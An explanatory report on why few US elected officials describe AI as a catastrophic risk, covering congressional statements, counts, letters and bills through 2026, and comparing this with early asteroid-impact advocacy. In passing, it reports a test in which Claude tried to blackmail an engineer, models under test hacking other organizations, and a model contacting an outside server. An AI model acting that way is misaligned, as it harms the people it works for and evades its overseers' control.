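# Why few elected officials speak of AI as a catastrophic risk

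## What catastrophic framing is and what an official weighs before using it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks associated with thinking, such as writing, programming and planning. Some of the scientists who developed the technology warn that a future system could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from people. Polls find wide public worry about AI, yet few elected officials give the same warning. Observers have offered six main explanations: fear of sounding like science fiction, too few staff who know the subject, voters who rank it low, the technology industry's money, accusations of letting China take the lead, and disbelief in the warning.

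Most officials talk about AI in some way, but few use *catastrophic framing*, which means publicly arguing for a policy on the grounds that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. The fear is usually about superintelligence and loss of control. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks, and loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes in ways people can no longer correct.

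### The statement of May 2023

Researchers had argued about the danger for decades, but the version that reached politics is a one-sentence statement. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published it on May 30, 2023, as DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and lists that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

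The statement's force came from its signatories. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in the field, head the list on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* page. The heads of three leading AI companies appear below them: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates also signed, as did Ted Lieu, a sitting Democratic congressman from California who has a computer science degree. Executives from Microsoft and Google signed, but none from Meta did, according to *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement from the day of the release. The center checked each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

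The organizers wrote in a preamble that it can be "difficult to voice concerns" about the gravest risks, and that they wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts shared those concerns. When a concern is common knowledge, each person knows that the others share it, and so expects less embarrassment from speaking. The statement itself contains no policy. That probably made it easier for people with opposed views on regulation to sign, but it also left a sympathetic legislator with nothing specific to propose.

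A year later, the effect on Congress was slight. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, issued a bipartisan road map for AI legislation in May 2024 after months of briefings. The Roll Call article *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* found one mention of existential risk in the road map and its accompanying material.

### What counts as the framing

A statement counts as catastrophic framing if an official makes it in public, it concerns humanity as a whole, and it serves as a reason for doing something. The official doesn't have to be certain that the catastrophe will happen. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, has said of the end of humanity that "even if there's just a one in a 1000 chance", Congress must not ignore it. The catastrophe also doesn't have to be the only reason given. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, used the framing in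 *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, where he discussed jobs, privacy, children's friendships with chatbots, electricity use and robot soldiers before asking how to stop humans from losing control of the planet.

One workable test for catastrophic framing is whether removing the catastrophe from a statement also removes a reason for policy. In September 2026, Sanders said that the builders of AI admit it could threaten humanity's future, and added, as Common Dreams reported, "That is why I will soon be introducing legislation to ban superintelligence". The threat to humanity is the only reason he gives for the ban in that remark. Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

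Much of what officials in Washington say about AI sounds alarmed but does not meet the test for catastrophic framing. Most often, they are concerned about present harms, and that concern can be very grave. Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, has said he fears democracies could collapse under the economic and spiritual effects of advanced AI. Such a collapse would not meet the test because people would still be alive and in charge of what followed.

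Concern about misuse is harder to separate from catastrophic framing. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, warns that "bad guys" could use AI to create new pandemics. In April 2024 Mitt Romney and three other senators proposed federal oversight of the largest models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Such a warning becomes catastrophic framing only when the official says the result could be the end of humanity. Romney came close when he told Roll Call that nothing yet restricted actions with "existential, or health, or other serious consequences", but the proposal itself was about dangerous people with better tools.

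An official may also fear losing a race to build AI. *What Washington Says About AGI*, an analysis for which an AI model researched every member's public statements, separates risk to humanity from risk to the United States. Some members who take artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people across most mental work) seriously worry only about China reaching it first. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, said that if America falls behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". Officials can also express both fears in the same speech. At a House hearing in June 2025, the Illinois Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix*, described it as the last of humankind fighting a rogue AI army, and moved directly to China's push to dominate AGI (U.S. Congress, 2025). The passage probably counts as catastrophic framing, because he offered the "nightmare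 scenario" as a wake-up call for Congress, but a listener could fairly have concluded that the enemy was China.

The definition of catastrophic framing excludes private worry, however deep. Such worry seldom leaves a record, although *Lawmakers gathered quietly*, a news report that the Office of Rep. Min reposted, describes a 2026 House roundtable where lawmakers met AI executives and academics and the discussion turned to fears of destruction. An official's silence is therefore weak evidence of what the official believes.

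Finally, support for AI rules on other grounds is not catastrophic framing, though it is the easiest thing to miscount as such. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a clause that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The Republicans who broke with their party over the clause cited deepfakes, jobs and states' rights, as The Markup reported in *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). The vote should not be read as a sign that 99 senators were alarmed about extinction.

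### Four hard cases

Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, opposed the same clause after the House had passed the bill and while the Senate was considering it. At a hearing on June 5, 2025, transcribed in the House Oversight Committee's *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she promised to vote no and complained that seizing private land "to link the future Skynet is not very Republican". Skynet is the machine intelligence that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. FOX 13 News, in *MTG says again she will oppose Trump's Big Beautiful Bill*, reported her reasons, which were that the clause violated states' rights and that AI could take the manufacturing jobs in her district. She also said that nobody knows what AI will be able to do in ten years, which is real unease about the technology. But her Skynet joke is not catastrophic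 framing, because none of her reasons for voting no depends on it.

Campaigners use a broader definition. If Anyone Builds It, the website for a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, has a page titled *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* that lists a similar remark about "skynet and the rise of the machines" as a sign of recognition. It also lists Donald Trump's remark to the podcaster Logan Paul in June 2024, when he was a former president running for office again, that some people say AI "takes over the human race". Trump was passing on other people's opinion, and he attached no policy to it. According to TIME's *Trump Worries AI Deepfakes Could Trigger Nuclear War*, most of his comments about AI in the interview concerned faked videos and the need to stay ahead of China. On September 14, 2026, as president, he wrote that AI "destroying Humanity"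 was "a HOAX", according to a Reuters story in Geo News, *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026). Both remarks mention the catastrophe without using it as a reason to act, so a keyword search would wrongly count them as catastrophic framing.

It is also safer to classify statements than people, because someone who uses the framing elsewhere may sign a letter that leaves it out. On May 13, 2026, 35 House members led by Robert Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, wrote to the National Cyber Director about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software flaws. Nearly all of the letter concerns finding and patching such flaws (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). In one passage, the members warn that future models may gain skills in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear research,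 and in AI research itself, before agencies can adjust. One of their seven requests is for a process to spot such jumps. The letter does not mention extinction or loss of control. Lieu, who signed the 2023 statement, also signed this letter, as did Beyer. The letter may leave out the framing because 35 people had to agree on the wording.

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican in the Senate, wrote to Trump's cabinet on the same day and about the same model. In the letter, which the Office of Sen. Jim Banks published as *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026), he argues that America must reach self-improving AI before China, rejects arms control agreements with Beijing, and asks what AI companies should have to report to the government. But he also wrote of "unresolved questions" about whether people can keep powerful systems under control, and he wanted the government to be able to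 test for loss of control. He did not say what would happen to humanity if control failed, so on a strict reading he falls just outside the definition. So does the founding announcement of the House's AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November 2026, which lists "loss of control over advanced systems" between misuse and national security, as Smalley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*. Someone who thinks "loss of control" is the Washington phrase for catastrophe would include both, and would find officials somewhat less silent about catastrophic risk.

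### How Congress shapes the choice

Congress has 535 voting members. The 435 in the House of Representatives face voters every two years, and the 100 in the Senate serve six-year terms. Each member has a personal office, where a few policy aides cover every subject. Committees employ more specialized staff. Committee chairs come from the majority party and choose the hearings. Party leaders, above all the Speaker of the House and the Senate majority leader, largely control which bills the full chamber votes on.

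Speaking out about AI gets an ordinary member of Congress attention, but only sometimes a hearing or a vote. Rep. Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for a budget bill of more than a thousand pages without knowing that it contained a clause on state AI laws, and she said that no lawmaker can realistically read everything in a bill that long. When she objected to the clause, Speaker Mike Johnson, who considered it vital to national security, indicated that it would stay, as Caldwell (2025) reported in *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. Members who want action on AI have to petition the same leaders. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that models under test had hacked other organizations, House members asked Johnson, in a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, to schedule open hearings with the companies' chief executives. A bipartisan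 group made a broader appeal that September, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan announced in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

Elections also put pressure on officials. In a primary, voters choose a party's candidate for the general election, and where one party dominates a district, the primary often decides who wins the seat. Turnout is usually low, so a modest amount of advertising can make a big difference. Much of that advertising comes from super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

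### The choice as a sum

An official deciding whether to use catastrophic framing can be pictured as adding up two columns and speaking when the first is larger:

**conviction + votes of people who care > ridicule + time spent learning + hostile money + the China charge**

Each of the six explanations for silence is a claim about one of these terms.

| Term | Explanation for silence | What the explanation amounts to |
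|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Disbelief | The official thinks the danger unreal or remote |
| Votes of people who care | Low priority among voters | Support is wide but salience is low |
| Ridicule | Fear of sounding like science fiction | The credibility cost is too high |
| Time spent learning | Thin staff expertise | Nobody in the office can defend the claim under questioning |
| Hostile money | Tech money in campaigns | Speaking invites a well-funded opponent |
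| The China charge | Ceding ground to China | Rivals can call caution a gift to Beijing |

Support here means the share of people who tell pollsters they agree with a position. Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they choose a candidate or name a priority. Credibility loss is the standing an official loses with colleagues, the press or voters by saying something they find absurd.

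The sum is an aid to thought. Nobody has measured its terms, and embarrassment and campaign money have no common unit. The terms also affect one another. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who applied neural networks to particle physics in the 1990s, needed little time to learn the subject, and says he has grown much more worried over the past five years. Beyer enrolled in a master's program in machine learning in his seventies, and his studies may have strengthened his conviction or resulted from it.

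An official's risk of ridicule depends heavily on who has already spoken. The 2023 statement was an attempt to reduce that risk by having famous people speak first, so that later speakers would not be alone. Trump's "hoax" post raises the risk, presumably most for Republicans, who would now be contradicting their own president. Even so, seven of the new caucus's 26 founding members were Republicans, though they joined under the milder wording.

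An official who wants AI companies to test and report on their models can also argue for it from cyberattacks alone. In November 2026, a Senate Commerce Committee (2026) letter urged the government's Super Intelligence Task Force to take on AI-enabled hacking, citing vulnerable websites, unauthorized software agents in bank accounts, data breaches in Japan and a Chinese model that tried to contact a server in China. Such arguments invite little ridicule and are compatible with wanting to beat China. Even an official who thinks the benefits of catastrophic framing outweigh the risks may therefore argue from cyberattacks and leave out human extinction.

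## How many officials have used it

No official body counts the members of Congress who have described AI as a catastrophic risk. The closest thing to a full count is *What Washington Says About AGI*, which one person posted in January 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is often discussed. The author spent a few hundred dollars to have Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for every member's public statements about AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about AI as a risk to humanity, and how far competition with China drove their views.

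Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, a little over a quarter of Congress. Of the other 380 or so, only about 20 spoke as if AGI were a serious prospect. Hundreds of members therefore talk about AI without mentioning this danger.

### Worry about humanity and worry about China

The author named the members who take AGI seriously, 21 in all, with a short verdict on each. Sorted by those verdicts, they fall out like this:

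| Main worry | Democrats and one independent | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity | Sanders (independent), Beyer, Blumenthal, Foster, Krishnamoorthi, Lieu, Sherman, Tokuda, Wasserman Schultz | Hawley, Moran |
| Partly humanity, or unclear | Murphy | Crenshaw, Rounds |
| Only or mostly losing to China | Slotkin | Burlison, Crawford, Guthrie, Mace, Ricketts, Westerman |

Eleven members, about 2 percent of Congress, are in the first row, and a few of those placements are uncertain. The author warns that the placement of Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, is based on very few statements, and that Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is still very focused on China.

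A place in the first row also doesn't prove that a member has used catastrophic framing, because the scoring measured how worried members were, not whether they gave that worry as a reason for policy. Ted Lieu has said that AI could "destroy the world, literally". But in 2024, when he co-chaired a House task force on AI, he told POLITICO that being scared of advanced models was not enough reason to legislate, and that he would need to know what harm a law was meant to stop. The story is on the Effective Altruism Forum as *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, has been more consistent. In a 2007 speech, long before the subject had any following in Washington, he called engineered intelligence a more explosive issue than the spread of nuclear weapons.

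Campaigners have reason to look for more names, but they have also found few. The page of officials' remarks at If Anyone Builds It includes eight statements that American politicians made in the summer of 2025. Only three mention the end of humanity or people losing control of AI. In one of the milder statements, the speaker says that experts disagree about whether AGI is years or decades away and that the future is too important to leave to chance.

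### Weaknesses of the count

Language models are unreliable at scoring things on a numerical scale. The author tried to steady each member's score by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability GPT-4o gave each. The author also checked the quotes in the post, spot-checked the scores, and reported few invented quotes and at least one minor mistake. The scores are probably good enough to distinguish Bernie Sanders from a member who has never raised the subject, but not to rank two members in the middle.

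One commenter, who had recently started working in policy, pointed out that public statements can differ from beliefs and votes. A member can express concern about a danger and then vote against every bill that addresses it, using the flaws found in any bill as an excuse. This would be a serious problem for a count of what officials believe, but it matters less here because catastrophic framing is a kind of public statement.

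A bigger limitation is that *What Washington Says About AGI* came out on January 16, 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos, before AI companies disclosed that models being tested had hacked other organizations, and before the surge of statements in September.

### The party pattern

The 21 names are ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Sanders. The analysis found, among all the members it scored, no obvious partisan split in taking AGI seriously, but the parties differ in what worries them. Eight of the eleven members worried about humanity are Democrats, while six of the seven worried mainly about China are Republicans. These numbers are small enough that a few speeches could change the pattern.

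The author also thought that members at both ideological extremes might worry about humanity more than moderates do, because the dots on a chart of worry against ideology seemed to form a U. A commenter showed how the U could appear even if worry and ideology were unrelated. If 50 of 500 members were moderates and 4 percent of every group were very worried, two moderates and 18 others would sit near the top of the chart, and the middle would look almost empty there. Near the bottom, 48 moderates would be enough to make the middle look as crowded as the sides. The author called this reasonable and conceded that there was no strong evidence for the U, but still suspected that it was real.

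By mid-2026 the parties had moved apart on AI in general. An editor sorted 256 members by hand for NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, using their statements and bills, then emailed every member to ask whether the label was right. The editor labeled nearly 70 percent of the Republicans generally positive about AI and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats generally critical. Fewer than 15 percent in either party took the opposite side. The labels cover everything from data centers to privacy, so they don't show how many members describe AI as a catastrophic risk.

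In their replies, anxious press aides for Democrats objected that "critical" was too simple, and the editor changed about a dozen Democrats' labels to "mixed". One was Dave Min of California, who had said in April that he feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not deal with AI. Asked about his label, he sent a statement that began with AI's "tremendous innovation" and went on to safety and jobs. Members who retreat from being called critical of AI seem unlikely to warn of human extinction.

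### The April roundtable

Rep. Dave Min made his remark at the House Oversight roundtable on April 16, 2026. In the news report that his office reposted, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, was the only member who raised fears of destruction. He asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

The other seven lawmakers in the story raised different issues, including government data typed into chatbots, AI-made pornography of real people, military AI that might refuse to kill, and energy use during a war with Iran. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, pictured a house on fire in ten years if Congress failed to set rules, but he was talking about working families and the institution itself. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional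 districts could attract AI firms.

Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered Crane directly: "I don't think it's going to kill us." But he still went on to ask for serious federal money for AI safety research. On a strict reading, Crane did not use catastrophic framing either, since he asked a question and attached no policy to it. Still, he is a Republican who was not on the January list, and he put the question to a room full of colleagues and executives.

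### Two letters with different signers

The letter of May 13, 2026 to the National Cyber Director had 32 signers when Axios first reported it in *Lawmakers press White House to act on AI cyber threats* (2026). The copy that the Office of Rep. Latta published has 35, of whom 19 are Republicans and 16 are Democrats. Five of the eight House members in the table's first row signed: Beyer, Foster, Krishnamoorthi, Lieu and Moran. So did Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who in 2024 had called licenses for advanced models "the wrong path". One sentence in the letter probably helped them agree. The members wrote that agencies must be able to recognize important new capabilities "regardless of how quickly one expects AI capabilities to advance", which people can support whether they expect superintelligence soon or not at all.

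The letter asking Speaker Johnson for hearings with AI executives came from a different group, most of whom have no record of concern about AI's risk to humanity. Rep. Greg Casar's office lists 19 signers, all Democrats, led by Casar of Texas and Delia Ramirez of Illinois. None of them is in the January table, and only Ro Khanna of California had also signed the May letter.

Fifty-three House members, including one nonvoting delegate, signed at least one of the two letters. That is roughly one in eight, and it is a fair minimum for the number who have asked the government to act on powerful models. It doesn't measure how many describe AI as a catastrophic risk.

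### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sponsoring the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a much clearer signal, because the bill's own definitions include catastrophe. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as either AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks or AI able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". Breaking the ban could bring up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors liken to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Sanders introduced the bill by saying "AI is an existential threat to humanity", as quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026).

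Few colleagues have visibly joined them. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), written on September 23, the day of the unveiling, names only Casar and Sanders as sponsors. In the same story, Khanna calls for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards and refers to "potential risks" without saying what they are. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Reason's article of November 19 still attributes the bill to Sanders and Casar. Members can add their names to a bill at any time, often without press coverage, so the official list of cosponsors may be longer than these stories suggest.

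Democrats do sign AI bills that rest on other grounds. The GUARDRAILS Act, introduced in March 2026, would protect state AI laws by repealing a presidential order on a national AI policy framework. It has 35 Democratic cosponsors and no Republican ones, according to AIP's *Guaranteeing and Upholding Americans' Right to Decide Responsible AI Laws and Standards* (2026). The superintelligence ban is far more drastic, and a member could share its sponsors' fear but still dislike prison terms or a new cabinet department. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on milder rules. Even a complete list of cosponsors would therefore undercount the people who use the framing.

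### What local officials told a survey

All of this evidence comes from officials speaking on the record. The best evidence of what elected officials tell researchers is older and comes from local government. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release.

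The officials became more pessimistic about AI within a year. In 2022, 37 percent expected its overall effect up to the year 2100 to be good and 35 percent expected it to be bad. In 2023, 22 percent expected it to be good and 55 percent expected it to be bad. The share who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent, and among Republicans from 43 to 68 percent. Democrats and Republicans expected similar risks but differed more over what to do about them.

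But the dangers that most of these officials expected were surveillance (83 percent), misinformation (69 percent) and political polarization (59 percent). None of the headline results concerns extinction. The closest topic was war between great powers, on which about a quarter answered "don't know". Pessimism about AI was already common among elected officials in both parties in 2023, but it was not about human survival. The survey included nobody from Congress or the state legislatures, and its later wave is more than three years old, so it doesn't show what officials think now.

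### Where the number stands in December 2026

Calls for action on advanced AI are no longer rare in Congress. Besides the two letters, several lawmakers have introduced bills to require "kill switches", or emergency shutdown mechanisms, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). Casar now also wants a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI, and thinks some Republicans might back it.

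Catastrophic framing has spread much less. Sanders, still its most prominent user, told the Senate on December 1 that AI could "threaten the very existence of humanity" and asked for a pause and a ban. Casar brings the January count of eleven to twelve. Adding Senator Banks and the 26 founders of the House's AI safety caucus, whose statements about "loss of control" fall just outside the strict definition, would bring the total to at most 39 out of 535, about 7 percent. The warnings of September 2026 brought in some others, but reaching one member in ten would take 15 beyond those 39. As of early December 2026, "few" is still accurate for Congress, though less clearly so than in January.

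## The fear of sounding like science fiction

Worried officials may stay quiet because they expect people to laugh at them. A member of Congress needs colleagues to cosponsor bills and reporters to return calls, and both depend on a reputation for sound judgment. Most political claims put little of that reputation at risk because listeners have heard them many times before. But many people know the idea of machines killing everyone mainly from films, and few can check the technical argument for it, so they tend to judge the speaker instead. If they decide that the member is gullible, they may stop trusting him or her on other subjects too.

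The first member to speak risks the most ridicule, because later speakers can point to colleagues who said the same thing. Suppose ten members are privately worried, and each would speak once enough colleagues had. One is willing to be the second speaker, another the third, and so on up to the eleventh. None will go first, so all ten stay silent. But if a colleague from outside the group speaks, the member who was willing to be second follows, then the next, until all ten have spoken, even though they are no more worried than before.

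Silence is harder to break when members also misjudge one another. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people in a group privately hold one view, wrongly believe that most of the others hold a different one, and act on that belief. The social psychologists Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport introduced the term in a 1931 book. The Behavioral Scientist's *Pluralistic ignorance* describes a 1993 study in which Prentice and Miller found that students thought they were less comfortable with campus drinking than their peers were. People make this mistake partly because they explain the same behavior differently in themselves and in others. A member who avoids the subject of extinction knows that embarrassment is the reason, but may assume that a silent colleague isn't worried.

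Silence alone doesn't prove that this is happening in Congress. The Behavioral Scientist points out that people may also keep quiet out of fear, indifference or real agreement, so a researcher has to measure both what they believe and what they think others believe. No published survey appears to have asked members of Congress about both. Learning what their colleagues think would be enough to let members speak up if they are wrong to expect ridicule, but it would make them more cautious if they are right.

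### What lawmakers and advocates report

The most direct evidence that extreme warnings about AI damage a speaker's credibility comes from a lawmaker who discounts people who make them. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) asked about him in an interview with a ranking member, the senior member of the minority party on a committee. The lawmaker said that anyone who comes with "extreme predictions like that usually undermines their credibility".

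The same lawmaker, a Democrat, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," so some of this was disagreement. But the first remark was about a type of person, and it would apply equally to any aide, lobbyist or colleague who brought such a prediction. Members who fear this reaction have reason to, at least on one committee. The lawmaker would only speak anonymously, though, so by that week scoffing at the warning may have become risky too.

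Evidence that officials worry in private comes mostly from people who want them to speak out. Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published by MIRI in the summer of 2025, he described a dinner with an elected official. Soares had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that their own worries were "much bigger than that" and that AI might start improving itself within three years and wipe humanity out.

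If the story is accurate, the guests had toned down their warning for an official who was already more alarmed than they dared to sound. Soares also wrote that some members of Congress had praised the book to him privately but that none would endorse it. He named nobody, and he acknowledged the common objection that politicians tell supporters what they want to hear. The dinner is better evidence than the compliments, because politely praising an author is easy, while the official went further than anyone at the table had asked.

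The people who build AI may also be softening their language for fear of sounding like science fiction. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express fear in private. An official who relies on those executives' public statements would then underestimate how worried they are and have fewer respectable people to quote.

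### Are blunt warnings better received?

Soares concluded that people who fear extinction should have the courage to say so plainly, especially in Washington. Listeners pick up on shame, so a speaker who seems embarrassed by a claim teaches the audience to find it embarrassing. A mild proposal can also make a grave warning look insincere, since someone who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for just an annual report. A person can name the danger they believe in while being polite and inviting disagreement.

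His best evidence is the response to his book, which has a blunt title and equally blunt text. He and his coauthor asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said there was no time. He had expected much less support. But most of the elected officials he approached declined to comment. Blunt language therefore seems to have worked well with people outside elected office but poorly, at least in public, with elected officials. He also had no comparison group, because nobody sent a hedged version of the book to similar readers.

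Soares's other example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction, but they were not. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. A friend who helped write the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares thought it had been too timid. He cited Ted Cruz and JD Vance, who had attacked AI regulation as a gift to China or to established companies, and argued that they talked about AI as an ordinary industry because nobody had told them otherwise. He conceded that the episode fit both views. His friend was impressed by the endorsements but added that bluntness could work in 2025 and still have failed in 2023.

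When readers debated *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* online, one agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed but thought it a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when the audience finds it strange, because listeners then feel that the speaker takes them for idiots. Another warned that people have learned to ignore anyone who says that a tiny chance of disaster deserves attention because the disaster would be so large. Soares blamed hedging for this and argued that speakers who think the danger is substantial do damage by calling it small.

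That reply is awkward for some of his allies in Congress. Don Beyer's remark about a one-in-a-thousand chance is the kind of argument Soares wants people to drop, unless Beyer really thinks the odds are that low. But the argument appeals to officials because their colleagues need only accept that the danger is possible, which is much easier to defend than a prediction. Soares has made a reasonable case that advocates can be blunter when they talk to officials in private, but he has shown much less about what happens to an official who is blunt in public.

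### Members who brought up the films themselves

A few members have used science fiction openly. Raja Krishnamoorthi's *Matrix* clip at the June 2025 hearing drew both praise and mockery. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, noted with approval that Krishnamoorthi meant the machine uprising literally, and called the hearing the most serious discussion of AGI Congress had ever held. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that praise in *Congress Asks Better Questions* but disliked the clip, which he said was not even from *The Matrix*. Mowshowitz, who is himself very worried about superintelligence, was objecting to the quality of the reference, but allowed that this kind of thinking can lead people toward important things.

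The clip also did not stop other members from taking the subject seriously. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. When Jack Clark, the company's head of policy, tried to reassure him, Dunn answered, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better." Nathaniel Moran asked about AI systems that do their own research, and Jill Tokuda brought up superintelligence with too little time left for an answer.

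In his essay on AI's threats, Bernie Sanders recalled HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that turns on its crew, and in the next sentence cited Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, who had told him that AI would become smarter than people sooner or later. The film gave him an image that readers already knew, and Hinton's warning lent it authority. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told a Senate hearing that the idea of AI as smart as a human is "very far from science fiction", a remark that If Anyone Builds It includes in its collection. He had little reason to say that unless he expected the audience to be thinking of science fiction.

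Little evidence suggests that these remarks hurt any of the three. Sanders later proposed a ban on superintelligence, and in September 2026 he was gathering senators for a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But three members are a poor sample. Sanders has spent decades holding positions that most of his colleagues reject, and Krishnamoorthi was the senior Democrat at a hearing about China, a subject that made him hard to dismiss as frivolous. Members who expect to suffer for showing a film clip presumably don't show one. The harm could also be hard to see, as when a colleague quietly decides not to cosponsor a bill.

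Films can also help people avoid the subject. In a 2025 exchange that MIRI reproduces, an interviewer asked Vice President Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. The interviewer made the question respectable by first setting aside "the ultimate Skynet scenario", in which everyone dies. Vance gave a thoughtful answer, saying he didn't know, because China might not pause.

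### Asteroids and the giggle factor

Astronomers once had a similar problem. By 1990 they had good evidence that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs and that smaller ones could still wreck civilization. Don Yeomans, who later led NASA's search for dangerous asteroids, called the usual response "the giggle factor". "People would laugh and say, 'Yeah, when was the last time?'" he recalled in The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013).

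Scientists were also wary of discussing the danger of asteroid and comet impacts. In *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, the astronomer Clark Chapman (1998), who took part in many of the events, recalls that the organizers of a 1988 conference on mass extinctions at first rejected a contribution by him and David Morrison. The organizers feared that talk of a present danger would distort a rational discussion of the past. After the two men appealed, they were allowed to put up a poster.

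Congress first took an interest in asteroid impacts through its staff. In June 1989 Morrison briefed about 25 congressional aides, including Terry Dawson, who worked for George Brown, the chairman of the House science committee. The AIAA, the professional society of aerospace engineers, then lobbied for a better search on the basis of its position paper, *Dealing with the Threat of an Asteroid Striking the Earth* (1990). At Brown's request, Dawson added a passage to NASA's authorization bill that directed NASA to conduct two studies, one on how to find asteroids and one on how to deflect them. The passage conceded that the chances of a large impact were "extremely small" but argued that the consequences would be so large that it was "only prudent" to assess the threat. This low-odds, high-stakes argument is the kind Soares distrusts, and it succeeded, although the request was only for studies.

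The press already ridiculed Vice President Dan Quayle, and when he told the aerospace engineers that he was concerned about asteroids, columnists and humorists mocked him. He was reportedly angry with the aide who had arranged the speech. Brown, who had a physics degree and a long record on science policy, could raise the same subject at much less risk.

The studies did little to stop the ridicule. One proposed six telescopes that would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run. The other took place at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, where supporters of the "Star Wars" missile defense program discussed using its technology against asteroids. The organizers kept reporters out, and critics suspected that weapons scientists wanted a new enemy now that the Cold War was over. NASA printed few copies of the reports and issued no press release. At a hearing in March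 1993, Brown told colleagues that he knew "the tendency is to be somewhat skeptical", and admitted that no asteroid had ever killed a constituent. *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown* (Morrison, 1999) reprints his remarks.

In July 1994 the fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter. They left black spots as large as the Earth, visible through backyard telescopes, and the story led the news around the world for a week. Before the last fragment struck, Congress asked NASA for a plan to find the most dangerous asteroids. Brown's committee also won House approval for an amendment that would have given NASA ten years to catalog every one wider than a kilometer.

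The plan took about a year, and by then public fascination had faded, Republicans had won control of the House, and Dawson was gone. NASA sent Congress the plan but recommended against starting it because money was short. Nobody held a hearing.

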